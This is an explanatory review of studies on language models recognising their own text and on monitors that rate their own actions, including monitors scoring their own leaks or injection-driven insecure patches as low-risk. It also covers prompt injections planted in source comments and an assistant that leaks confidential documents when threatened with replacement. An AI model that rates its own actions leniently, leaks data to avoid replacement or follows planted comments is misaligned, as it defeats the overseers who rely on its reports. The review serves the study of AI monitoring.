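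A strong model asked to pick out its own answer can do well by choosing the better one. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30 per cent of the time. If both models had recognised their work, both figures would be above 50 per cent. Across the ten models, weaker ones tended to pick stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

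On a few questions, some models picked their own answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The answers to these questions often had an obvious giveaway, such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. However, no more than five of the ten models scored above 70 per cent on any question, and models did no better on the questions they had written themselves.

Models in both studies seem to have judged quality when asked about authorship. In Davidson and colleagues' test, the models claimed the best of several unnamed candidate answers as their own. In the other study, they chose from a list of famous names and mostly attributed the text to GPT or Claude.

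### A chat model that succeeded

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, got a more positive result from a small open model. They compared the base version of Llama-3-8B, which was trained only to continue text, with the chat version, which was trained further to answer users. The texts were news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of human-written passages.

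When the chat model saw one of its own texts next to a human one, it could pick out its own in all four collections. In three of them, it could also tell its texts from those of other AI models. But its texts were often longer, and it was using length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from human ones, but it mostly lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models. The base model could not recognize its own texts.

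Both versions used length as a cue. The base model wrongly attributed the longer texts to someone else, while the chat model correctly attributed them to itself. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own output looks like during its later training, which exposed it to a lot of that output. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The chat model may have learned what chat assistants in general sound like, which would help it tell its own texts from human writing but not from other assistants' writing.

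The researchers also showed the chat model one text at a time. It did better than guessing on three of the four collections, scoring 57.2, 61.0 and 65.8 per cent, while the base model stayed within two points of 50. The scores measure how often a model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's, whether or not it actually answered yes. A model that denied writing every text could still score well if "yes" was slightly more probable after its own. Bai and colleagues counted final answers, so the same model would have done badly on their test.

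Ackerman and Panickssery then looked inside the model for the source of this judgement. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed one and denied writing the other, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. This gave them a direction, a pattern of numbers they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. Adding it at the right strength in the middle of the network made the model claim every text, including those written by people, and subtracting it made the model deny every text. Removing the pattern altogether cut the share of texts that the model claimed from about half to under 30 per cent.

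Applying the pattern only to the text the model was reading also changed which of two texts it chose as its own. So the model has something like an internal signal for "mine" that affects its answers. But the signal isn't proof of authorship, because it was most active on cheerful, conversational texts and least active on unpleasant or technical ones.

### Why the studies disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, ran these different kinds of test on the same models. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, everyday conversation, safety-related questions and code. A model had to either pick its own text from a pair or say whether it had written a single text. For single texts, the researchers told the model that half of the texts were its own, and gave its own texts and other models' texts equal weight in the score. A model that always said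 no therefore scored 50 per cent instead of 90.

To separate recognition from quality, they used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The larger the gap between a model's rating and its rival's, the more often the model picked its own text. Against much weaker rivals it was nearly always right, and against stronger ones it often did worse than guessing. The researchers then estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same rating:

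| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all models with a rating | 59.9% | 54.0% |

The difference between these two columns could explain most of the disagreement between the earlier studies. A model shown two texts can compare them and has to choose one, so it can't avoid claiming authorship. With a single text, it also has to decide how much evidence is enough to claim authorship.

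The comparison at equal ratings is the best evidence here that recognition involves more than quality, but equal ratings only mean that the two models are equally popular with voters. A judging model that simply prefers its own style would still choose its own text more than half the time, and this method would count that as recognition. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for length, the clue that had helped Llama-3-8B.

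The position of the texts matters too. In a separate set of tests, where the candidate texts appeared in assistant turns instead of a user turn, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 79.2 per cent with pairs but only 54.4 per cent with single texts. The other model's texts also had the assistant label, so the label couldn't show which texts Claude had written.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. Most of the reasoning models did best on the safety questions, where refusals can reveal which model wrote a text. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, refused to answer most of them. Claude Opus 4.1 was good at judging single texts in three of the four subjects but much weaker on code. A monitor for a coding agent usually reads one stretch of code at a time, which is one of the harder conditions in these tests.

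### Training can improve recognition

Training can make a model better at identifying its own texts. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small open models to do this, using at most a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of test generally improved results on others, including tests that used a single text and, less reliably, tests on other subjects.

The training also made the models more likely to judge their own text the better of two, by a median of 25 percentage points. As with the 2024 training experiments, a model may just have learned to pick the same text whatever the question is. To avoid this problem, the researchers had the models rank a list of answers to everyday requests. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS-20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven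 training conditions. The link between recognition and preference therefore also appeared in a different task for two of the three models.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to say it had written Qwen's texts, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. This suggests that the training teaches a model which style to call its own, whether or not it actually writes that way.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tried to improve the answers without this kind of training. Their three models averaged between 39 and 49 per cent accuracy on single texts, even though the models' internal activity differed depending on who had written the text. The researchers used examples by known authors to build a classifier from that activity, then edited the activity so that the model would give the classifier's answer. Average accuracy rose to 83 per cent for Qwen, 66 per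 cent for Llama and 88 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Because the classifier does the recognising, the result shows that the evidence is present in the model's activity, but not that the model can use it. Accuracy still depended on the source of the other texts, with the edited Qwen reaching 99.5 per cent when distinguishing its own texts from human ones but 65.7 per cent when distinguishing them from Llama's.

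Other training can remove a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after training on narrow, harmful material. The same training reduced their self-recognition to chance. Training them to recognise their own text could reverse the misbehaviour, but so could the other kinds of training that the researchers used to restore lost abilities. Self-recognition itself may therefore not have caused the improvement.

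### The latest results

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 models on 15 tasks, including self-recognition. In this task, a model continues a short passage, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. They show the model the pair, labelled as the work of two unnamed entities. In half of the task, the model says which entity it is. In the other half, it sees a new pair and matches each text to one of the entities. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

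Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, was the only one to score above 50 on every task in the benchmark, so it beat guessing on this one. The three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right, so Li and colleagues credited all their human participants with 100 per cent.

This is one of the easier tests of self-recognition because the other author is always a person, and Ackerman and Panickssery had found that even a small chat model can distinguish its texts from a person's. The matching half of the test doesn't require self-recognition, because a model could match texts by two other authors to the labelled examples in the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of the original 2024 version of the task as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

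Neither AwarenessBench nor the study by St. Amand and colleagues includes a model released in 2026, so the best current evidence is about the previous generation. The strongest of those models could often pick their own text out of a pair, even against an equally rated rival. With a single text, the best estimate of accuracy was 61.5 per cent. With that accuracy, a monitor that tried to be lenient only towards its own model's actions would make many mistakes.

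Newer models may well do better. Models with higher Arena ratings were better at recognizing their own text in pairs in all four subject areas, partly because a stronger model's text is more often the better one. In some safety schemes, developers secretly replace some of a strong agent's output with a weaker model's. The agent might notice the substitution from the drop in quality alone.

A model that denies writing a text it wrote may still respond to it differently than to another model's text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that each of five chat models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own writing than when reading another model's, even though nobody had asked it who the author was.

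## Signs of recognition in a model's predictions

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's predictions, without asking it anything. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If those probabilities depend on who wrote the text so far, authorship affects the model whether or not it can name the author.

Entropy measures how uncertain such a prediction is:

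H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of one possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes −0.97 × ln 0.97, about 0.030, and the others about 0.046 each, so the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If each token instead has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

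Surprise is a related quantity, −log *p* for the token that actually comes next. In the first example, the likely token has a surprise of 0.03 nats and each unlikely one 4.6 nats. Low surprise is expected when a model reads its own text, because it picked those tokens according to its own probabilities. Entropy is more informative here because it describes the prediction before the next token is known. If entropy is lower when a model reads its own text, something in the text so far has made the model's predictions more certain.

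### Five models reading one another

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, published in May 2026, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions by Llama-3.1-70B, an open chat model from Meta. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, equivalent to effectively one option for the next token. On ordinary web text without chat markers, it was 1.74 nats, equivalent to nearly six equally likely options. But the two kinds of text differ in more than authorship, and a chat-style explanation is probably easier to predict than a random web page, whoever wrote it.

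To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers had five chat models (Llama and models from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families) answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Each model read all five sets of answers, presented in assistant turns, and its predictions were most certain, with the lowest average entropy, on its own answers. If one model's answers had been easier to continue, all five models' predictions would have been most certain on that model's answers.

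Llama's predictions were also most certain on its own answers when those answers appeared in a user turn or without any markers, although the gap was largest in assistant turns. Some of the effect should therefore remain when a monitor reads quoted text from its own model.

The pattern held when all five models played the same character, either a pirate or a scientist. In a separate test, Llama wrote and read text as eight characters. Its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

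### Size and training

The effect grew with model size. G. and Lindsey found essentially none in models with about 2 billion parameters, while models with about 70 billion had an average entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. This means their predictions were effectively spread over roughly 10 to 50 per cent more options on another model's text. The comparison could understate recognition in small models, because the other texts always came from the same suite of much larger models, and a small model's own answers may be more erratic than those texts.

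The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no special response to the Llama answers. But the chat version had written those answers, so this was not a test of the base model on its own text. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, allowed a better test because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers had each copy read its own answers and those of the other models:

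| Training stage | What the model learns from | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Only in assistant turns |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | In all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by automatic checks | In all three formats, with a wider gap |

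So the effect appeared before the model had learned from its own answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes preference pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the better answer and a very small one wrote the worse. Training on these answers from another company's models still made OLMo-3 more certain when reading its own text.

G. and Lindsey suggest that a feedback loop causes this, though they say the explanation is incomplete. Training on assistant turns makes the model's predictions in those turns more confident, so its answers contain fewer tokens to which it assigned a low probability. Processing these more predictable tokens then makes its predictions even more confident.

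The role of each training stage may also vary between models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured general certainty, not recognition, in the earlier OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the effective number of options by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

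### The effect of a surprising token

The feedback loop requires surprise at one token to affect uncertainty about the next. To test this, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added a single token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ *a* × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, so S − H is how much more surprising a token was than expected.

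To see what the two constants do, suppose H is 1 nat and *a* is 0.2. If β is zero, a token with a surprise of 1 nat leaves the entropy unchanged, and one with a surprise of 3 nats raises it to 1.4 nats. If β is −0.3, the first token lowers the entropy to 0.7 and the second raises it only to 1.1.

In the experiment, *a* was similar for chat and web text, and for the chat and base versions of Llama on web text. β was strongly negative only in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. But the chat measurements came from the start of an answer, so part of that fall may just reflect how quickly the next words become easier to predict once a sentence is under way.

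This mechanism could produce the result with the five models even if they had no concept of authorship. Another model's answer contains more tokens that the reading model would not have chosen, and each of them raises the reading model's uncertainty.

The researchers then looked for a signal inside Llama that carries this effect. They averaged the model's internal activity after tokens of similar surprise to get a series of patterns from low to high surprise. Pushing the activity towards the high-surprise patterns raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it towards the low-surprise ones reduced it. The model also had an internal representation of its own entropy, but pushing this across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly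 comparable, but the contrast is large.

Surprise is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced Llama's turns in a conversation with a small Qwen model's, keeping the format the same, Llama represented surprise and entropy in almost unrelated directions of its internal activity. They do not know how the model distinguishes the two kinds of text.

Yang and colleagues independently support the link between surprise and uncertainty. When they replaced the start of a model's output with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then fell as the model continued with its own text. This happened in both base and chat models. In a simple simulation of an agent's task, unexpected feedback from the environment also raised uncertainty, though less in models with heavier chat training. A real agent's transcript alternates between the model's words and tool results,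 and nobody has measured the self-recognition effect in such transcripts.

### How a model reports a foreign opening

Chat models also seem to settle on a topic before they write anything. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and made similar requests in seven other subjects. In 50 attempts at each request, the chat version chose far fewer different topics than the base version. The researchers then prefilled the answer with a topic of their own, such as "Haggis is". In the chat version, the rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open request than after a request to describe haggis, while the base version showed the reverse. (One sentence in the paper reverses the chat result, but the figure and the abstract agree on the direction given here.)

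Llama could sometimes report the insertion as well. The researchers told it there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had written the start of its answer, and asked it at the end whether this had happened. In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

They then tested whether this verdict relied on the same surprise signal. A language model stores the results of processing earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. The researchers replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the request about haggis, without changing the visible text. An answer that began with haggis now matched what the model had stored, and the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The same swap could also make Llama falsely report a prefill when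 it had freely chosen another topic. This was possible in all eight subjects, although the timing of the swap mattered.

The swap worked even when the answer was already finished and Llama was about to analyse it, so the verdict cannot be a simple readout of how uncertain the model had been while writing. The researchers also split the swap's effect into a part along the model's directions for entropy and surprise and a remainder. The remainder reproduced the full effect, while the entropy and surprise part alone left the verdict unchanged.

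So Llama detects a prefill by comparing the answer with information it stored while reading the request, and it makes the comparison only when it has to report. It may be comparing the answer with a plan, but the stored information also contains the request, so it may partly be checking whether the answer fits the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes that a comparison with earlier intentions could explain self-recognition more generally. Such a comparison cannot explain how a model recognises a text pasted into a new conversation, because the model has no earlier intention to compare it with.

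The two mechanisms may explain a disagreement in earlier work. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues found that judges' preference for predictable text did not depend on whether they had written it. Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability hardly affected a small Llama model's answers about authorship. In one of their datasets, the model's own text was more predictable than the human text in 99 per cent of pairs, yet the size of the difference was almost unrelated to how strongly the model claimed its own text. Predictability could influence a model's reaction to a text without determining its answer about who wrote it.

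### Claiming a style

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion study from June, showed Llama-3.1-70B pasted one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind, and asked whether the author was "Me" or someone else. The model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written at normal settings, and close to zero for summaries written by people.

That is much better than most of the results from direct questions about single texts, but the test was easier. Llama claimed summaries by its own base version, and others that G. labels "instruct-off-policy", about as readily as its own. It also stopped claiming its own summaries when it had written them at a very high randomness setting. The model seems to be judging whether it would normally write a text, rather than whether it did.

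Llama was also given passages it had memorised, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. It can predict these almost word for word, so its entropy is very low, yet it gave "Me" a probability near zero. Predictability therefore cannot fully explain which texts Llama identifies as its own. It may still contribute, with recognition of the real author overriding it in famous cases. G. notes that Llama is very good at identifying well-known authors from short passages, and that this ability shares some internal features with self-recognition.

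Memorised text is also a problem when using entropy to detect a model's own writing, because both produce low values. Context matters too. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tried to separate news summaries written by four small models from human ones. When the model was given the original article and instructions, its average surprisal on each summary gave an AUROC of at least 0.97. Without that context, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.52. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity still scored about 0.99, but it had mostly learned to distinguish AI text from human text. The version trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries was just as accurate on summaries written by a model from the Ministral family.

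Predictability explains much of the difference between characters. G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters and then, as the default assistant, judge whether it had written them. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. For each character's summaries, G. subtracted the character's entropy from the assistant's. The larger this gap, the less often the assistant claimed the text, with a correlation of −0.81.

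When Llama judged as a distinctive character, such as the pirate, a better measure was how much more certain the character was than the default assistant on the same text. G. also tried the other characters as the reference, and the assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. The model may in effect be comparing how likely the character and the assistant are to have written the text. But G. found no such reference for the default assistant, so why it does not claim memorised text remains unexplained.

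An experiment in the appendix complicates the idea that explicit reports bypass entropy. G. pushed Llama's activity along its main direction for upcoming entropy. A strong push one way made Llama claim nearly every summary as its own, including those written by humans, and a push the other way made it deny writing nearly all of them. The swap experiment found no role for these directions in reports of a prefill, but they clearly affect answers about pasted text. Because answers about Llama's own summaries and human ones shifted together, the push seems to have changed Llama's willingness to say "Me" more than its ability to tell the texts apart.

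### Reacting without reporting

A model can therefore react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. The drop in entropy is largest in assistant turns, but St. Amand and colleagues found that models are typically less accurate in those turns when asked to identify their own text.

A developer choosing a monitor cannot conclude from its wrong or uncertain answer about who wrote a text that authorship has no effect on it. Greater certainty about the next word is also not the same as leniency, since a model could find an action entirely predictable and still rate it as dangerous.

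## Monitors that review their own actions

Only a monitor's ratings can show whether it is lenient towards its own actions. Khullar and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far in March 2026. They kept the action the same, changed where it appeared in the conversation, and compared the ratings.

### The same patch in three positions

Their coding tests use patches, which are sets of changes to a program's source code. Suppose an agent has written a patch for a reported bug, and a developer wants the agent's model to rate it before anyone merges it.

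In the same-turn format, the developer asks the model to write the patch and then rate it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the developer asks for the rating in a new user message. The baseline is a fresh conversation in which the developer pastes the bug report and the patch into a user turn and asks for a rating in the same turn.

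The requests are otherwise much alike. All use the same correctness scale, where 1 means the patch does not address the bug and 10 means it should pass every test. The same-turn request contains the phrase "your patch", but the previous-turn request has only "the above patch", so the model can work out whose patch it is only from the role label and the text itself.

Khullar and colleagues also varied which model or person had produced the action. In some tests the monitor reviewed an action it had generated itself (on-policy), while in others the researchers could prefill the assistant turn with an action from another source (off-policy). If the assistant label alone made monitors lenient, they would be just as lenient towards another model's patch placed in the assistant turn.

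### Code, emails and scams

The first dataset comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. They ran the tests on each patch to see which ratings were right.

For the second dataset, the researchers planted comments in the source files. These comments appeared to come from the software's maintainers and encouraged insecure code. Such a prompt injection can work because a coding agent has good reason to follow the maintainers' wishes but can't easily check who wrote a comment. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the injection and introduced a vulnerability. The monitor either rated the security risk from 0 to 10 or decided whether to approve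 the patch.

Two more datasets cover computer use. One has 200 prepared scenarios, half with phishing or scam emails and half with other content such as fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications. The models under test did not choose the actions in this dataset, so it is off-policy. The other dataset uses scenarios by Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which an AI assistant that handles a company's emails is threatened with replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. In this dataset, the models rated their own leaks.

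The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two of GPT-OSS. All came out in 2024 or 2025.

### More lenient ratings

On the SWE-bench patches, the monitor's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own patch a turn later, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. The monitor therefore scored a failing patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in the fresh conversation and about 11% in the same turn.

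The scores of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, which lowered AUROC. A uniform rise would have left it unchanged. Working patches may have had less room to rise, since a patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, the developer finds it harder to tell bad patches from good ones.

Monitors also rated their own insecure patches as less risky and were more likely to approve them. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection when the patch was their own. Every patch in that dataset contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a mistake. But because the dataset had no safe patches, it can't show whether the monitors had also become worse at telling safe code from insecure code.

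The most extreme changes came in the computer-use tests. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Such reversals were rare, and reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Even a few matter, because no threshold above zero will catch an action with a score of 0.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the study, reports average risk ratings for 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. The researchers made it look as if the model had taken the action, then asked it to rate the risk. The average was 82 out of 100 in a fresh conversation and 61 when the model was asked one turn after the apparent action. These actions were off-policy, so an action's position in the conversation can by itself make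 a monitor more lenient in some settings.

Both versions of the study conclude that the bias is strongest when the model acts and rates in the same turn, but their results don't settle which format is worse. In the workshop version's table, risk ratings fell by 15.6 points when the model rated its action in the same turn and by 20.4 points when it did so a turn later. In the later paper, the same-turn format had the lower AUROC, while the previous-turn format produced more approvals of insecure patches.

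The results for essays on ethical dilemmas are also hard to interpret. A table in the 2026 paper ranks ten models by how far their harm ratings shifted, and describes seven of them as more critical of essays that appeared to be their own. The workshop version has the same ten figures, but reports that when the rating came a turn later, it shifted towards leniency in 57.3 per cent of cases and towards strictness in only 14.6 per cent. These results would be consistent if the table's signs were the wrong way round, because a negative shift in a harm rating means more leniency.

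In the computer-use tests, Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. A monitor that denies taking an action probably wouldn't excuse it, so the published shifts may overstate the average effect.

The bias showed no consistent trend when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning in the tests with insecure code, though it weakened in some cases. They suggest that the exchange became less on-policy in those cases, because the software removes the reasoning that led to an action before the model rates it.

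### Position and authorship

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.99 for two different baselines. In one passage, the baseline is models rating their own patches in a fresh conversation, so the fall to 0.89 shows the effect of position. In another, it is monitors rating someone else's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so the fall shows the effect of authorship. Both can be correct, which would mean that the monitor loses accuracy only when the patch is its own and also appears in an assistant turn.

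The paper is also inconsistent about which model did the rating. The main text identifies the monitor as Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the caption of the figure it cites, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison between authors also changes the monitor, and the difference may arise because Claude is better at reviewing code. The comparison between positions is safer because it avoids this problem as long as one model gave all the ratings.

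Better evidence on authorship comes from tests in which each model rated patches by all the others. Moving from a fresh conversation to the previous-turn format generally raised scores most when a model rated its own patches. This also counts against the idea that the fresh-conversation prompt merely sounds harsher, because a harsher prompt should have lowered the scores of other models' patches too.

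These tests measure how much a monitor's scores change between formats. A developer may instead want to know whether a monitor judges its own actions more leniently than those of other models. Gabriel Wu, who works on a method called confessions that uses the previous-turn format, raised this question in the public discussion of the paper. He pointed out that a fair comparison must account for some models acting worse than others, and proposed comparing two averages for each pair of models.

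Suppose model A gives its own actions an average risk score of 3 and model B's actions a 6, while B gives its own actions a 5 and A's a 4. B's actions are probably worse, because both monitors score them higher. The scores the models give themselves average 4, and the scores they give each other average 5. Each monitor and each author counts once in both averages, so differences in how strict the monitors are and how risky the actions are don't affect the gap. The models are therefore one point more lenient towards their own actions on average.

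Khullar replied with a grid of scores for every pair. In a fresh conversation, the monitors were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. They were more lenient towards their own in the previous-turn format, and Wu concluded that the answer for confessions was clearly yes. He also noticed that nearly all the other models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, even in a fresh conversation. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, because monitors that separate working patches from failing ones almost perfectly should give the stronger model higher scores. The 0.99 may therefore not hold for all the monitors and patches in the study.

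Confessions, in which a model reports after its main answer whether it cheated or broke instructions, may also be less affected by the bias. OpenAI rewards the confession separately from the answer. It argues that an honest confession is often easier to produce and check than an answer to the task, since a model that cheated on a coding test can just show how it did so. This training directly discourages leniency, so results from models that were only asked for a rating may not apply to confessions.

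### Why tests on stored actions miss the bias

If a monitor is more lenient toward actions because it wrote them, testing it on a fixed set of other models' actions will not reveal this, even if the developer uses the same prompt as in the finished system.

Suppose a developer plans to have an agent rate each of its actions a turn later. To choose a threshold, she takes ten bad and ten harmless actions by another model, places each in an assistant turn, and asks the agent's model for risk scores. Later she collects ten equally bad actions that the agent took itself. The harmless actions get the same scores in both cases:

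| Actions | Risk scores |
|---|---|
| Another model's bad actions | 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 |
| The agent's own bad actions | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 |
| Harmless actions | 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

On the stored actions, a threshold of 5 misses one bad action in ten and raises no false alarms. On the agent's own actions, the same threshold misses four in ten and still raises no false alarms, so nothing in the monitor's output would make the developer suspicious.

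Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem. She would have to set it at 3 to get back to one miss in ten, and the monitor would then flag three of the ten harmless actions. The AUROC has fallen from 0.98 to about 0.90, so no threshold works as well on the agent's own actions as a threshold of 5 did on the stored ones.

The problem with testing on stored actions comes from who wrote them, not from storing them. For the previous-turn test, Khullar and colleagues put a model's recorded patches back into the assistant turn, and the bias still appeared. A developer can therefore build a useful fixed test from the monitor's own output, but has to collect new actions whenever the model changes. Another model's actions are a better guide when the finished system will review every action in a fresh conversation, because authorship made little difference there.

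### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a monitor that it wrote an action has the same effect as showing the action in an assistant turn. They presented insecure patches in a fresh conversation and told the monitor that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average risk scores in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the patch came from the model's own earlier turn, the scores fell well below that range.

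Chae and colleagues later found an average label effect of 0.43 points on story constraints. The apparent contradiction with the finding on patches is partly a matter of scale. Their scale runs from 1 to 7, so 0.43 points is equivalent to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, only a little outside the half-point range. For research proposals, the label raised the overall score by the equivalent of about 0.2, well inside that range. An effect that one group reports as a bias could therefore fall within the range that the other treats as negligible.

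The material may explain some of the rest, since whether a patch has a vulnerability is less a matter of opinion than whether a story idea is good. Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for tasks with verifiable answers or when authorship is implied.

An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect of a stated author varied with the judge and the document. When the label named a rival model as the author, Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 points higher, while Gemini rated a text about Cournot 0.28 points lower.

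Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only in fresh conversations, where monitors were hardly lenient to begin with. Their result therefore shows that telling a monitor "you wrote this" does not create the bias. They did not test whether the opposite statement could remove it, for example if a developer left the action in the assistant turn but told the monitor that another model had written it.

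### What might cause it

Chat models also showed lower entropy on their own answers, especially in assistant turns, which may be related to the monitoring result. A model might rate an action as less risky if it predicts that action easily. But the monitoring study did not measure entropy, so this link is a guess.

Another possibility is that models stick to what they have already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for various cities. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and gave a final answer. The researchers left its first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5 per cent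 when it couldn't. Some of this difference is random variation, because a model that can't see its earlier answer has to choose again. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer was another model's, so it wasn't just copying whatever answer it saw. This also suggests that disowning an action in the assistant turn might work.

The workshop version of Khullar and colleagues' study found something similar with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that had no correct answer. Models became highly confident in an option after choosing it. Since no option was correct, the choice itself seems to have raised their confidence.

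A third explanation is that models have had little practice at correcting themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, so the models could find many of the errors but did not do so without the cue. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings did not consistently improve with more reasoning, though. They should have if this were the whole explanation for lenient monitors, since reasoning models often use such words when checking their work.

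Other explanations have less support. A commenter on the paper asked whether a monitor is more lenient because the action appears twice in its context, or because the context includes the steps that led to the action. The action is not repeated in the printed previous-turn prompt for code, which shows the patch only once. The earlier steps could matter more, particularly if a planted comment is still in the conversation and influences the monitor as it did the agent. But the comment should then also make the monitor lenient towards other models' patches in the same position, and that effect was much weaker. Another reader saw the bias as a human weakness that models have learned to imitate. Khullar and colleagues also compare it to the way people defend a decision because they made it, but they do not claim that the two have the same cause.

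### Moving the review to a fresh conversation

The obvious remedy is to copy the transcript and the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is easier to implement and takes less computation, because the software can reuse the stored results of processing the conversation so far. Khullar and colleagues think this shortcut probably makes monitoring worse. The monitor that approves actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes further than using a new conversation and leaves out the agent's own words.

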